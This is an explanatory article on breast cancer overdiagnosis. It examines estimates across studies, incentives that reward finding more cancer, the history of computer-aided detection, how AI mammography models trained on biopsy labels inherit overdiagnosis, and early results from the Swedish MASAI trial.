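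Age has a large effect on overdiagnosis, as the results for older women show. The interval between screens may matter less. In Ryser and colleagues' model, 15.4% of screen-detected cancers were overdiagnosed with a mammogram every two years and 14.6% with one every year. However, England, which screens every three years, has one of the lowest estimates of overdiagnosis.

Estimates of overdiagnosis also depend on the length of follow-up, especially for DCIS. *Influence of follow-up, screening age, interval, and compliance on overdiagnosis* concludes that reliable DCIS estimates need at least 20 years. Estimates can still disagree even with very long follow-up. *Age Limits of Breast Cancer Screening with Mammography*, a German model that follows women for their whole lives, estimated that 49% to 57% of cases were overdiagnosed, most of them DCIS.

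| Study | Women | Share of which cancers | DCIS included? | Estimated overdiagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blyuss and colleagues | England, screened every 3 years at 50–70 | Screen-detected | Yes | 3.7%, or 9.5% without correction |
| Ryser and colleagues | US, screened every 2 years at 50–74 | Screen-detected | Yes | 15.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | Australia, screened from 50 and followed to 85 | All in screened women | Yes | 21% |
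| Miller and colleagues | Canada, screened every year for about 5 years, starting at 40–59 | Screen-detected | No | 22% |
| Bleyer and Welch | US, 40 and over | All | Yes | 31% |
| Welch and colleagues (2016) | US, 40 and over | All | Yes | About 37% |
| Richman and colleagues | US, 70 and over | All in screened women | Yes | 31–54%, or 15–44% with a stricter definition |
| *Age Limits of Breast Cancer Screening with Mammography* | Germany, modelled over a lifetime | All | Yes | 49–57% |

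For women screened between about 50 and 74, studies that compare individual women or model the silent period mostly give estimates of overdiagnosis from about 4% to 22%. Many of the higher figures come from national trends, where the baseline is disputed, or from women over 75. The German model is an exception, and the paper on it describes overdiagnosis as its most uncertain result.

A woman deciding whether to be screened may find absolute numbers more useful. For every 1,000 women who attend every screen, Blyuss and colleagues estimate about 3 overdiagnosed cancers in England, or 7 without their correction. The Swedish trial gives 4.3 over 20 years. *Benefits and harms of mammography screening* gives 15 per 1,000 women invited, but that figure uses Bleyer and Welch's 31%, so it depends on the same baseline.

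Estimates of the balance between benefit and harm vary just as widely. The Swedish figures imply two deaths prevented for each woman overdiagnosed. The Australian figures imply 20 deaths prevented and 25 extra diagnoses per 1,000 women, but the number of deaths prevented is probably too high, because the women who attended screening were healthier. If screening instead cut deaths by 20% to 30%, closer to the result of the pooled trials, it would have prevented about 7 to 10 deaths per 1,000 women, or one for roughly every three extra diagnoses.

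## Why health systems reward finding more cancer

Nobody can tell an overdiagnosed woman from one whose life mammography saved, so both cases look like successes to the women, to their doctors and in the statistics. The more cautious reading of the Australian figures suggests that screening overdiagnoses three women for each one it saves. If so, all four have the same reason to believe that screening saved their lives.

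Finding more cancer brings rewards besides gratitude. Doctors face lawsuits for missed cancers but not for overdiagnosed ones, insurers pay for each test and procedure, and governments set targets for early diagnosis.

### The popularity paradox

Doctors who test more people, or use a more sensitive test, find more indolent cancers. Those patients do well, so survival rates rise and more people believe the test saved their lives. Patients and doctors then want more testing, which finds still more indolent cancers. Screening researchers call this the popularity paradox. The textbook chapter *What screening does* explains it using mammography programs, and Welch said in an interview with Nogueira (2020) that screening becomes more popular the more overdiagnosis it causes.

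Suppose two tests each find ten progressive cancers. In each group, seven patients would have survived anyway, one survives because of early detection, and two die. The second test also finds 40 indolent cancers, and all 40 of those patients live after treatment they didn't need. Each test saved one life, but the second has 48 survivors who could credit it with saving theirs, while the first has 8.

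Survival rates can also mislead people about which cancers have seen the most progress. AUA Daily News' *The hidden cost of looking harder for cancer* (2026) reports a lecture in which Welch compared melanoma with lung cancer. Ten-year survival for melanoma rose from 50% to nearly 100% between 1971 and 2018, although the death rate did not fall. Lung cancer's death rate halved, but survival improved only slightly. Much of the progress against lung cancer came from people not smoking, which survival rates don't capture because they include only people diagnosed with the disease.

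News coverage adds to the demand. The Conversation's *Celebrity campaigns are a distraction from the real risks of cancer screening* describes two common stories, one about a person saved by a routine test and one about a person who couldn't get the test. Overdiagnosis has no equivalent story because the patient doesn't know it happened. Screening can even come to seem like a duty. The Irish Times' *Medical Matters* describes a University College London study in which about two-thirds of women called people who skip screening "irresponsible".

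Doctors have their own reasons to approve of screening. IAI's *You can't test your way to health* points out that most people who have a screening test get good news, which pleases both patient and doctor. The survey by Wegwarth and colleagues also found that most American primary care physicians take better survival rates as proof that screening saves lives.

The loop has limits. The Irish Times also reports that only about half of people in the UK who receive a home bowel cancer test return it, and that 72% of Irish women invited for a mammogram attend. Demand can also drop quickly. In South Korea, thyroid operations fell by a third within a year after doctors publicly explained the problem of overdiagnosis.

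### Why missing a cancer carries more blame

Suppose 1,000 patients each have a doubtful spot on a scan. Five of the spots are progressive cancers that doctors could cure now but not later, 15 are indolent cancers, and 980 are harmless. If doctors dismiss all 1,000, five patients will come back with advanced cancer, and each can show a court the spot on the old scan. If doctors biopsy all 1,000, 980 patients will learn that they don't have cancer, and 20 will be treated and do well. Treatment won't have helped 15 of those 20, but nobody can tell which ones.

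An overdiagnosed patient therefore has almost no basis for a lawsuit. She could sue over a careless operation, but not over the diagnosis, because the pathologist was right that she had cancer. A doctor who wants to avoid being sued should biopsy the spots whether or not this is best for patients. In this example, biopsy might well be best, since saving five lives may justify 15 unnecessary treatments, but the legal incentive would be the same if there were 150 indolent cancers.

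Like fear of lawsuits, the memory of missed cancers favors more testing. A radiologist may remember for years a patient whose cancer she missed, but she never learns which patients she overdiagnosed. It is hard to say how much either pressure changes what doctors do.

AI could complicate the legal position. In a 2022 article, the physician Joann Elmore and the radiologist Christoph Lee warned that nobody has settled who is responsible when a doctor using AI misses a cancer. AuntMinnie's *What lessons can be learned from mammography CAD?* quotes their prediction of "complex and prolonged, multiparty malpractice lawsuits". If a radiologist dismissed a spot the software had marked, a stored copy of the mark could also become evidence against the radiologist, which would give radiologists another reason to follow up every mark.

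### Fees and targets

Korean clinics charged for thyroid scans, and many American doctors also earn more when they provide more tests and treatments. A suspicious mammogram can lead to more scans, a biopsy, surgery and radiation, and insurers generally pay for each whether or not the cancer was dangerous. *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* (Jain, Cheatham and colleagues, 2024) argues that regulation, payment and companies' business models are so poorly connected that AI may raise costs considerably without improving patients' health.

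Official targets can have a similar effect even where doctors don't earn a fee for each test. In 2019 England's National Health Service set a goal of diagnosing three-quarters of cancers at stage 1 or 2 by 2028, up from about half. The aim is sensible, because patients with early cancers usually do better. But suppose a region diagnoses 100 cancers a year, 50 of them early. It could reach the target by catching 25 of the late cancers sooner, which might save lives, or by finding 100 additional indolent cancers, which would make 150 of 200 diagnoses early without catching any of the late ones sooner. Prospect's *The dark side of early diagnosis* (2018) makes the general point that early diagnosis can improve the health service's performance while wasting its resources.

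Screening programs also try to raise attendance. IAI notes that doctors are often graded on whether they provide preventive services. HSE's *Ethical Issues in Population Cancer Screening Programmes*, a review for Ireland's health service, explains that high attendance matters because even the most accurate test cannot lower a population's mortality if few people have it. The review also describes a growing concern that efforts to raise attendance may make screening less of a free choice. A person who declines the test after learning about overdiagnosis may have made a good decision, but she lowers the attendance figure as much as someone who forgot the appointment.

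### How computer-aided detection spread

Computer-aided detection (CAD) was an earlier generation of software for reading mammograms. It marked suspicious areas on the image, and the radiologist decided whether any needed follow-up.

The early evidence was promising. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms that had originally passed as normal, including 31 from women who later developed interval cancers. The radiologists identified the cancer in 42.1% of their readings of those 31 mammograms with CAD, compared with 32.2% without it. They also recalled 23.9% of the healthy women for further tests with CAD, compared with 16.9% without it.

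Those numbers look much worse in ordinary screening, where only about 5 women in 1,000 have cancer. Even if CAD improved detection by the same ten percentage points for every kind of cancer, it would find one extra cancer per 2,000 women screened, and recalling an extra 7% of the healthy women would add about 140 recalls.

Reader studies of this kind also change how radiologists behave. Lee explains in UW Medicine's *Mammography experts caution against assuming AI’s benefit* that a typical set of 240 mammograms might include 100 cancers. The radiologists know that cancer is far more common than usual and that researchers are comparing them with a computer, so they look harder.

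The US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography in 1998. Congress then required Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, to cover it, and Medicare raised its payment in 2002. Radiologists used CAD for less than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001 and for 74% of those in the Medicare population by 2008, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015).

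The timing suggests that payment drove the increase. In Health Imaging's *AIM*, Joshua Fenton, a family physician at the University of California, Davis, who studied CAD for years, said that its use "skyrocketed" after Congress acted. But *CAD adoption up after Medicare coverage decision* (Nafziger, 2010) reports that some radiologists doubted that money had much influence. In these years, clinics were also competing for patients and replacing film with digital mammography, which made CAD easier to use. Lee says that a clinic offering new technology can attract women who worry about finding cancer early, even if nobody has shown that the technology helps. Payment was probably a major cause, but its effect is hard to separate from the others.

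### What large studies of CAD found

In 2007 Fenton and colleagues published a study of CAD in everyday practice, which Imaging Technology News (2007) described as adding to a growing controversy. The study covered 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven facilities began using CAD during that time, so the researchers could compare those facilities' results before and after.

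Lehman and colleagues later studied 625,625 digital mammograms from 323,973 women, read by 271 radiologists between 2003 and 2009. The radiologists used CAD for about four-fifths of the mammograms. The table gives the main results of both studies. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whose mammograms are read as normal.

| Measure | 2007 study, before CAD | 2007 study, with CAD | 2015 study, without CAD | 2015 study, with CAD |
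|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.10 | 4.06 |
| Invasive cancers found per 1,000 | 2.98 | 2.63 | 3.05 | 2.91 |
| DCIS found per 1,000 | 1.17 | 1.57 | 0.95 | 1.19 |

In the 2007 study, CAD clearly led to more false positives, and biopsies rose by 20%. Sensitivity also rose, but the women screened with CAD had only 156 cancers, so the rise could easily have been due to chance (*P* = 0.32). Fenton and colleagues estimated that CAD caused 157 extra recalls and 15 extra biopsies for each additional cancer found, close to what would be expected from the early reader study.

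Critics objected that some of the facilities had just begun using CAD, so their radiologists may not have learned to ignore its false alarms. But the results were similar when the researchers left out each facility's first three months with CAD. A larger study of 1.6 million mammograms, summarized by NEJM Clinician, found a much smaller rise in recalls, from 8.4% to 8.9%, but still no gain in sensitivity.

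The extra false positives had disappeared by the time of the 2015 study, but CAD still didn't improve any measure of accuracy, even after Lehman and colleagues excluded each radiologist's first year with it. Among the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD, sensitivity was lower with it (83.3% versus 89.6%). They may have paid less attention to areas the software left unmarked, or used CAD for harder cases. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup.

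CAD consistently found more DCIS. It was good at spotting the calcium deposits that often accompany DCIS. In the 2007 study, DCIS rose from 28% to 37% of the cancers found, a barely statistically significant increase (*P* = 0.049). In the 2015 study, the odds of finding DCIS were 39% higher with CAD (95% confidence interval 3% to 87%), while the number of invasive cancers found did not rise.

In *Short-term outcomes of screening mammography using computer-aided detection*, Fenton and colleagues studied 409,459 mammograms from 163,099 women aged 67 to 89 on Medicare. They also found more DCIS with CAD. The ASCO Post quotes their warning that many of these cases may be overdiagnosed, particularly in older women. However, the invasive cancers in women screened with CAD were somewhat more often at an early stage, so CAD may have had some benefit that the accuracy figures don't show.

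Based on Lehman and colleagues' figures, radiologists used CAD to read about 26 million American screening mammograms a year. If CAD caused the whole difference in DCIS, which was 0.24 per 1,000 mammograms, it led to roughly 6,000 extra DCIS diagnoses a year. An unknown share of these were overdiagnoses.

The negative studies did little to reduce the use of CAD. Radiology Business reports that 91.4% of digital mammography facilities had it in 2008 and 92.3% in 2016. Medicare paid about $7 per mammogram for CAD and many private insurers paid more than $20, for a total of over $400 million a year. Medicare stopped paying for it in 2018, 11 years after Fenton's first study.

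### Is AI repeating the history of CAD?

Elmore (one of Fenton's co-authors) and Lee argued in a 2022 article that AI was following the same path as CAD. Companies were again winning FDA clearance with small reader studies, and clinics were adopting the software before anyone knew whether it helped patients. They also warned of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a computer's judgment. UCLA Health quotes them as saying that CAD's false positives led to overdiagnosis of DCIS. False positives and overdiagnosis are different harms, but both can increase when a radiologist recalls more women, because the extra recalls will find more DCIS as well as more harmless spots.

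Elmore and Lee wanted insurers to pay for AI only if it improved patients' outcomes. They suggested judging its benefit by whether it finds more invasive cancers with a poor outlook and reduces the number of interval cancers.

In February 2026 the cardiologist Eric Topol argued in *Why All Mammograms Should Incorporate A.I* that AI had passed this kind of test. Modern systems learn from very large numbers of mammograms and are far more accurate than CAD. In a Swedish randomized trial of more than 105,000 women, AI increased cancer detection by 29% without a significant rise in recalls, and there were 12% fewer interval cancers. Topol acknowledges that nobody has yet shown an improvement in survival, but thinks the fall in interval cancers makes it likely that AI will improve survival.

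This is a strong reply, because CAD never produced results comparable to the Swedish trial's, but CAD had a randomized trial too. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) involved 31,057 British women and found that one radiologist with CAD detected about as many cancers as two radiologists without it. That did not establish that CAD would help in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, and the American studies suggest that it didn't. The Swedish trial also compared two radiologists with AI plus, in most cases, one radiologist, so American clinics could see a different effect.

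A 2014 study found that three-dimensional mammography increased cancer detection by 29%. Cary Gross, who studies the cost of breast screening, told AuntMinnie that finding more cancers was not the same as improving patients' outcomes.

Better accuracy doesn't change the payment incentives either. RadNet, which runs more than 400 American imaging centers, charges women $40 for an AI reading. Topol considers such charges unacceptable and suggests paying the software company perhaps $1 per mammogram instead. Americans have about 40 million mammograms a year, so using AI for all of them would cost about $1.6 billion at RadNet's price and $40 million at Topol's. At either price, the company would earn the same amount whether or not its software helped women live longer.

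## What an AI model learns from cancer diagnoses

An AI model that reads mammograms learns from old mammograms and the diagnoses that followed them. Pathologists made those diagnoses by deciding whether tissue met the definition of cancer, and indolent cancers meet it too. A model can therefore become very good at predicting diagnoses without getting any better at telling which cancers are dangerous.

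### Training on biopsy results

Developers usually build these models by supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce the label attached to each image in a large set. *A Multi-Modal AI System for Screening Mammography* (Park, Witowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at New York University from about 500,000 mammography exams. The researchers labeled a breast "malignant" if a pathology report from the 120 days after the exam showed that a biopsy had confirmed cancer. Radiologists also drew boxes around the tumors they could see, to train the model to locate them.

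The model uses a large number of adjustable values to compute a score between 0 and 1 for each image. The training software calculates a penalty that grows with the distance between the score and the label (1 for cancer, 0 for no cancer). It then changes the values slightly to reduce the penalty and repeats the process with more images. After many rounds, the scores match the labels about as closely as the images allow.

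A common penalty is −log(*p*) for an image with the cancer label and −log(1 − *p*) for one without it, where *p* is the score. Suppose a share *q* of images with a certain appearance have the cancer label. Their average penalty is −*q* log(*p*) − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*), which is lowest when *p* = *q*. Training therefore pushes the score toward the probability that a pathologist will diagnose cancer.

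The probability of a cancer diagnosis is the sum of the chance of a progressive cancer and the chance of an indolent one. For example, 100 spots of one kind on mammograms might include 30 progressive cancers and 10 indolent ones, while 100 spots of another kind include 10 progressive cancers and 30 indolent ones. A well-trained model would give both kinds a score of 0.4, although the first is three times as likely to be dangerous. The image may contain clues that would separate the two kinds, but training doesn't reward the model for using them.

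Researchers often measure accuracy by the AUC, or area under the curve. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with the label than to a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The New York system reached 0.945.

Even a model with an AUC of 1 would reproduce the overdiagnosis in its labels. Ryser and colleagues estimated that about 15% of screen-detected cancers are overdiagnosed in American women screened every two years. If about 15% of the cancers in the training data were overdiagnosed, about 15% of the cancers that a perfect model flagged would be too. If the model also found small cancers that radiologists had missed, they would count as successes once a pathologist confirmed them, whether or not they were indolent.

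The labels can also miss dangerous cancers. If a radiologist overlooked a tumor and the woman noticed a lump a year later, the 120-day rule would leave her original mammogram without the cancer label. The training data would count her progressive cancer as no cancer, even though it counts other women's indolent tumors as cancer. In a related problem called selective labels, researchers know the answer only for patients whom somebody decided to test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on diagnosing heart disease, cites research showing that uneven testing can bias both a medical model's training and estimates of its accuracy.

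Slow-growing cancers are probably overrepresented among the labels too, because screening finds them more easily than fast-growing ones. The New York researchers partly avoided this by including diagnostic exams, which doctors order for women with symptoms or an earlier abnormal result.

### Adamson and Welch on the missing gold standard

A gold standard is a test whose result doctors can treat as the truth when they judge other tests. In *Machine Learning and the Cancer-Diagnosis Problem*, Adamson and Welch (2019) argued that early cancer has no such standard, because a pathologist can only judge how the tissue looks at one moment. They concluded that machine learning will make diagnoses more consistent but these diagnoses "won't necessarily be closer to the truth" (quoted in Healthcare IT News).

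Pathologists often disagree about early lesions, so a patient's diagnosis can depend on who reads the slide. A model trained on many pathologists' diagnoses gives the same answer every time, which has some value. But that answer is close to an average of their opinions, and averaging removes only the errors that differ from one pathologist to another, so if most pathologists diagnose a certain harmless lesion as cancer, the model will too.

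After Google Health researchers reported that their AI identified breast cancer on mammograms better than radiologists did, Adamson and Welch applied this argument to breast screening in a Miami Herald article, *Using artificial intelligence to diagnose cancer could mean unnecessary treatment*. They predicted that AI would find subtler abnormalities and lead to more biopsies. Pathologists would then have to judge more tissue in the gray area between cancer and not cancer, where their diagnoses are least predictive of the patient's outcome.

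Riboldi (2020) explains in *Artificial intelligence is prone to overdiagnosis* that AI may also encourage doctors to order more exams by making them faster and cheaper to read. Suppose 1,000 exams lead to five cancer diagnoses, one of which is an overdiagnosis. If cheaper reading doubles the number of exams and the extra patients are similar to the original ones, the number of overdiagnoses also doubles, even if the AI reads each image exactly as a doctor would. The number of people helped doubles too, so the balance of benefit and harm stays the same. That balance worsens if the extra patients have a lower risk of dangerous cancer, which seems likely when testing spreads beyond the people who most need it.

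This prediction is less convincing for organized breast screening, where the program decides whom to invite and how often, so cheaper reading might only save money or radiologists' time. The argument fits skin checks and thyroid scans better, because clinics can offer them to anyone who will pay.

### What accuracy means in studies of melanoma AI

Studies of melanoma AI still use the pathologist's diagnosis as the correct answer. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, a meta-analysis by Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues (JAMA Dermatology, March 2026), combined 11 studies with more than 2,500 patients. The studies tested dermatologists or AI on dermatoscope images collected from patients as they came to the clinic. In all 11, a pathologist examined the tissue to decide whether a suspected melanoma was real. For spots that looked harmless, some studies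 relied on follow-up or expert opinion instead.

AI and dermatologists performed about equally well. The pooled sensitivity was 80.9% for AI (95% confidence interval 63.6% to 94.5%) and 78.6% for dermatologists (67.5% to 88.1%). Specificity was about 75% for both. Results varied widely between studies, with AI sensitivity ranging from 16.4% to 100%.

In the three studies that tested AI and dermatologists on the same patients, AI had higher specificity and similar or lower sensitivity. In one of them, by Winkler and colleagues, dermatologists identified 32 of 38 melanomas and AI identified 31, but AI correctly cleared 88.9% of the other spots, compared with 72.1% for the dermatologists. Dermatologists who used the AI had a sensitivity of 91.9%, higher than either alone, and a specificity of 83.7%. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues suggest that AI could therefore reduce unnecessary biopsies. These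 results are evidence against the prediction that AI will always lead to more of them.

However, a model can produce fewer false positives without reducing overdiagnosis. Adamson, Naik and colleagues estimated that about half of the melanomas diagnosed in White American men in 2018 were overdiagnosed. Suppose 50 of the 100 melanomas in an accuracy study were overdiagnosed. A model that flagged only the 50 dangerous ones would be extremely useful to patients, but its sensitivity would be 50%, well below that of current AI. A model that flagged all 100 would have a sensitivity of 100%. Measured this way, a model's sensitivity falls when it doesn't flag indolent melanomas.

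The meta-analysis also found weaknesses in how the studies chose patients and determined the correct diagnosis. Nine of the 11 included only pigmented or suspicious spots, so their results may not apply to routine skin checks. Nine did not report whether the pathologists knew what the dermatologists had diagnosed. A pathologist who knows that a dermatologist suspects melanoma may be more likely to diagnose it, which would make the dermatologist look more accurate.

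### A Danish comparison of two labels

In *An Economic Approach to Machine Learning in Health Policy*, Daysal, Mullainathan and colleagues (2024) tested how much the choice of label matters. They trained two models to decide which women to screen for breast cancer. One predicted whether a screening mammogram would lead to a diagnosis of invasive cancer, and the other predicted whether the mammogram would look abnormal.

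Abnormal mammograms are recorded automatically and could be used as labels, but more than half of those from 2011 to 2019 must have been false positives or in situ cancers. There were about 714 abnormal results per 100,000 women per year in that period and only 311 invasive cancers, even counting those found outside the program.

Both models used the same information, including a woman's age, her family history, whether and when she had first given birth, and 581 variables from her earlier medical claims and prescriptions. The researchers developed the models with the records of 441,515 women aged 50 to 69 who were screened in 2009 and 2010, training and testing them on separate groups.

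The models predicted their own labels about equally well, with an AUC of 0.629 for invasive cancer and 0.625 for an abnormal mammogram. These scores are lower than the New York system's because the Danish models did not use images. If one woman's screen led to a diagnosis of invasive cancer and another's did not, the first model would give the diagnosed woman the higher score about 63 times out of 100, while ranking by age alone would do so about 58 times.

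Even this small improvement could be useful. If Denmark had started screening at 53 instead of 50, it would have missed 10.1% of the invasive cancers that the program found. If it had instead skipped the same number of screens for the women with the lowest scores, it would have missed 7.5%.

To compare the effects on health, Daysal and colleagues used the introduction of national screening between 2007 and 2010. They studied parts of Denmark that had no earlier program and compared the incidence of large tumors (2 cm or more) and small ones before and after it began. As Welch and colleagues had done with American data in 2016, they counted the extra small tumors that were not offset by a fall in large ones as overdiagnosis:

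Overdiagnosis = (rise in small tumors − fall in large tumors) / rise in small tumors

Among all the women, small tumors rose by 99 per 100,000 per year and large ones fell by 41, which gives an overdiagnosis rate of 59%. The study then split the women at each model's median score. The table shows rates per 100,000 women per year, calculated from the study's results.

| Model and group | Large tumors before screening | Fall in large tumors | Rise in small tumors | Estimated overdiagnosis |
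|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer, high risk | 197 | 79 (40%) | 117 | 32% |
| Invasive cancer, low risk | 79 | 18 (23%) | 64 | 72% |
| Abnormal mammogram, high risk | 158 | 54 (34%) | 137 | 61% |
| Abnormal mammogram, low risk | 104 | 28 (27%) | 60 | 54% |

Estimated overdiagnosis was 32% among women ranked high-risk by the invasive-cancer model and 61% among those ranked high-risk by the abnormal-mammogram model. The paper gives the falls in large tumors as 31% and 16%, which are smaller than those in the table because it subtracts the fall in low-risk women.

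By these estimates, the abnormal-mammogram model did not help to avoid overdiagnosis, since the women it ranked as high-risk had slightly more overdiagnosis than those it ranked as low-risk. Its ranking also seems to have depended heavily on age. After adjustment for age, the women it ranked as high-risk no longer had a larger fall in large tumors than the others, while those the invasive-cancer model ranked as high-risk still did.

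The results for low-risk women also support Adamson and Welch's concern about examining more people. Among women the invasive-cancer model ranked as low-risk, screening produced about 2.6 surplus small tumors for each large tumor it prevented, compared with about 0.5 among high-risk women.

### How far to trust the Danish estimates

The study is a working paper, and its design makes the overdiagnosis rates themselves unreliable. Like the estimates from American trends, these rates depend on what would have happened without screening. The researchers assumed that breast cancer would have stayed equally common.

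Lead time also probably makes all the overdiagnosis estimates too high, because the study included only women aged 50 to 69 and so missed any later fall in diagnoses among women too old for the program. Daysal and colleagues note that Danish studies that follow individual women tend to find overdiagnosis of 2% to 3%, while those that compare fixed age groups find 30% to nearly 50%. On the other hand, the tumor records in Daysal and colleagues' study cover only invasive cancer, so the estimates leave out DCIS.

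The difference between the two models is more reliable than either rate alone because the researchers evaluated both models in the same way. But lead time could distort the comparison if the abnormal-mammogram model tends to select women with slower-growing tumors. The size of the difference also depends on which years the analysis includes. Without the years when the program was being introduced, the estimates of overdiagnosis are about 30% and 53%, and large tumors fall by nearly the same amount in the two high-risk groups (39% and 37%). The evidence that the better label reduces overdiagnosis is therefore stronger than the evidence that it prevents a larger share of large tumors.

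The mortality data are inconclusive. Cancer mortality fell by about half among women whom the invasive-cancer model ranked as high-risk, far more than the roughly 20% reduction that randomized trials attribute to screening. But treatment improved during the same years, and the researchers could not rule out that it improved most for these women, so they based their main comparison on tumor size.

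These models also choose whom to screen, a different task from reading a mammogram. The study is good evidence that two models with nearly the same AUC can have different effects on patients, but it cannot show how much a different label would change an AI that reads images. A label of biopsy-confirmed cancer, like the one in the New York system, already excludes the false positives that made the abnormal-mammogram label poor, but it still includes indolent cancers.

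### An algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness

Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer, who both worked on the Danish study, had already measured the effects of a poor label in another part of medicine. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, published in 2019 by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined software that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The software's developers had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care in the following year. Sicker patients usually cost more, and insurers already had the data.

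The researchers compared the software's scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large hospital. The software predicted costs accurately for both groups. But Black patients' care cost about $1,800 a year less than that of White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had more difficulty getting care. The software therefore scored them as healthier than they were. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the program, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. The researchers calculated that if equally sick patients had been equally likely to qualify, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those who qualified automatically, instead of 17.7%.

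Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the same records with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk 3% when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic illnesses. Each model predicted the other's label reasonably well. The largest gap was in costs, where the cost model's highest-risk patients accounted for 16.5% of all spending and the illness model's for 12.1%.

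Doctors made the final decision about many patients, but they corrected little of the error. Of the patients who entered the program, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Radiologists who supervise an AI would find it even harder to correct for overdiagnosis, because they cannot see which cancers are indolent, whereas doctors can count a patient's chronic illnesses.

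*On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) argues that bias from a poor label is harder to detect than other kinds. The software that predicted costs would have passed any test of whether it predicted them fairly. The researchers found the problem only because the hospital also had good records of illness. Cancer registries have no equivalent record of which tumors would have caused harm.

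Giving a model more information can make its decisions worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that developers should sometimes leave out information that is linked to the label in one direction and to the true outcome in the other. Income could be an example for thyroid cancer in South Korea, where richer people had more diagnoses but lower mortality. A model trained on diagnoses could use income to predict them more accurately while directing more scans to the people least likely to die of the disease.

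### Why outcome labels are hard to get

Even a model trained on patient outcomes would have trouble telling progressive cancers from indolent ones, because doctors treat almost everyone they diagnose. If the label is death from breast cancer, a woman cured of a progressive cancer gets the same negative label as a woman treated for an indolent one.

A model trained on such labels would learn which cancers doctors fail to cure. It might give a low score to a dangerous but curable cancer, which is what screening is supposed to find. Daysal and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing groups of women, but a group comparison cannot supply a label for any one woman's mammogram.

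Breast cancer deaths also take years to occur and are rare in any one group of women. In the Canadian trial, 500 of the about 45,000 women assigned to mammography died of breast cancer over 25 years. A developer who waited that long for labels would have images from outdated machines. The New York data, collected between 2010 and 2020, already mix older two-dimensional mammograms with newer three-dimensional ones.

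Hospitals often lose track of patients long before their outcomes are known. *Breast Cancer Recurrence Risk Prediction Based on Multiple Instance Learning* (2025) aimed to estimate from microscope slides how likely a patient's cancer was to return. It considered using recurrence or death within two years as the label, but too many follow-up records were incomplete, so it trained the model on pathologists' ratings of low, medium or high risk instead.

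## What trials of AI screening tools have measured

Researchers who test AI in a screening program would have to wait many years to count deaths, as would developers who want outcome labels. Published trials have therefore measured earlier results, such as cancers found, women recalled and readings saved. None has yet reported whether AI prevents deaths.

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), the Swedish trial that Topol cited. Its researchers also counted interval cancers for two years after screening, which gives some idea of whether the extra cancers found in the AI group were dangerous.

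### How the Swedish trial used AI

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 to have a mammogram every 18 to 24 months, and two radiologists normally read each one. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to this standard double reading or to reading supported by AI. The women did not know which group they were in, but the radiologists did.

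*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which a commercial system called Transpara gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. The score determined how many radiologists read the examination.

| AI score | Risk category | Reading procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | Low | One radiologist |
| 8–9 | Intermediate | One radiologist, with AI marks on suspicious areas |
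| 10 | High | Two radiologists, with AI marks |
| Above about 9.8 | Extra high | Two radiologists, who were to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm |

Radiologists could see the score from the start, but they were supposed to read the mammogram themselves before turning on the marks. Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to influence the radiologists. A radiologist who knows the score should raise fewer false alarms on low-scoring mammograms, where cancer is rare, and look harder at high-scoring ones, where it is common.

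Only 7.2% of examinations scored 10, so most of the rest needed only one radiologist. Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the control group. They often overruled the software, recalling only 38.9% of the women it rated as extra high risk.

The AI group had 1,110 recalls and the control group had 1,027. Of the 83 additional recalls, 76 led to a cancer diagnosis and 7 were false positives. AI therefore added about one recall for each extra cancer found, compared with an estimated 157 for CAD in Fenton's 2007 study.

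### Did AI reduce interval cancers?

The main outcome in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) was the rate of interval cancers, which was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. Given the size of each group, these rates correspond to about 82 and 93 interval cancers.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading | Difference |
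|---|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 | |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 | +76 |
| of which invasive | 270 | 217 | +53 |
| of which in situ | 68 | 45 | +23 |
| Interval cancers (approximate) | 82 | 93 | −11 |
| All cancers (approximate) | 420 | 355 | +65 |

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers than screening without it, and was followed by about 11 fewer interval cancers (cancers diagnosed between screening rounds). The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

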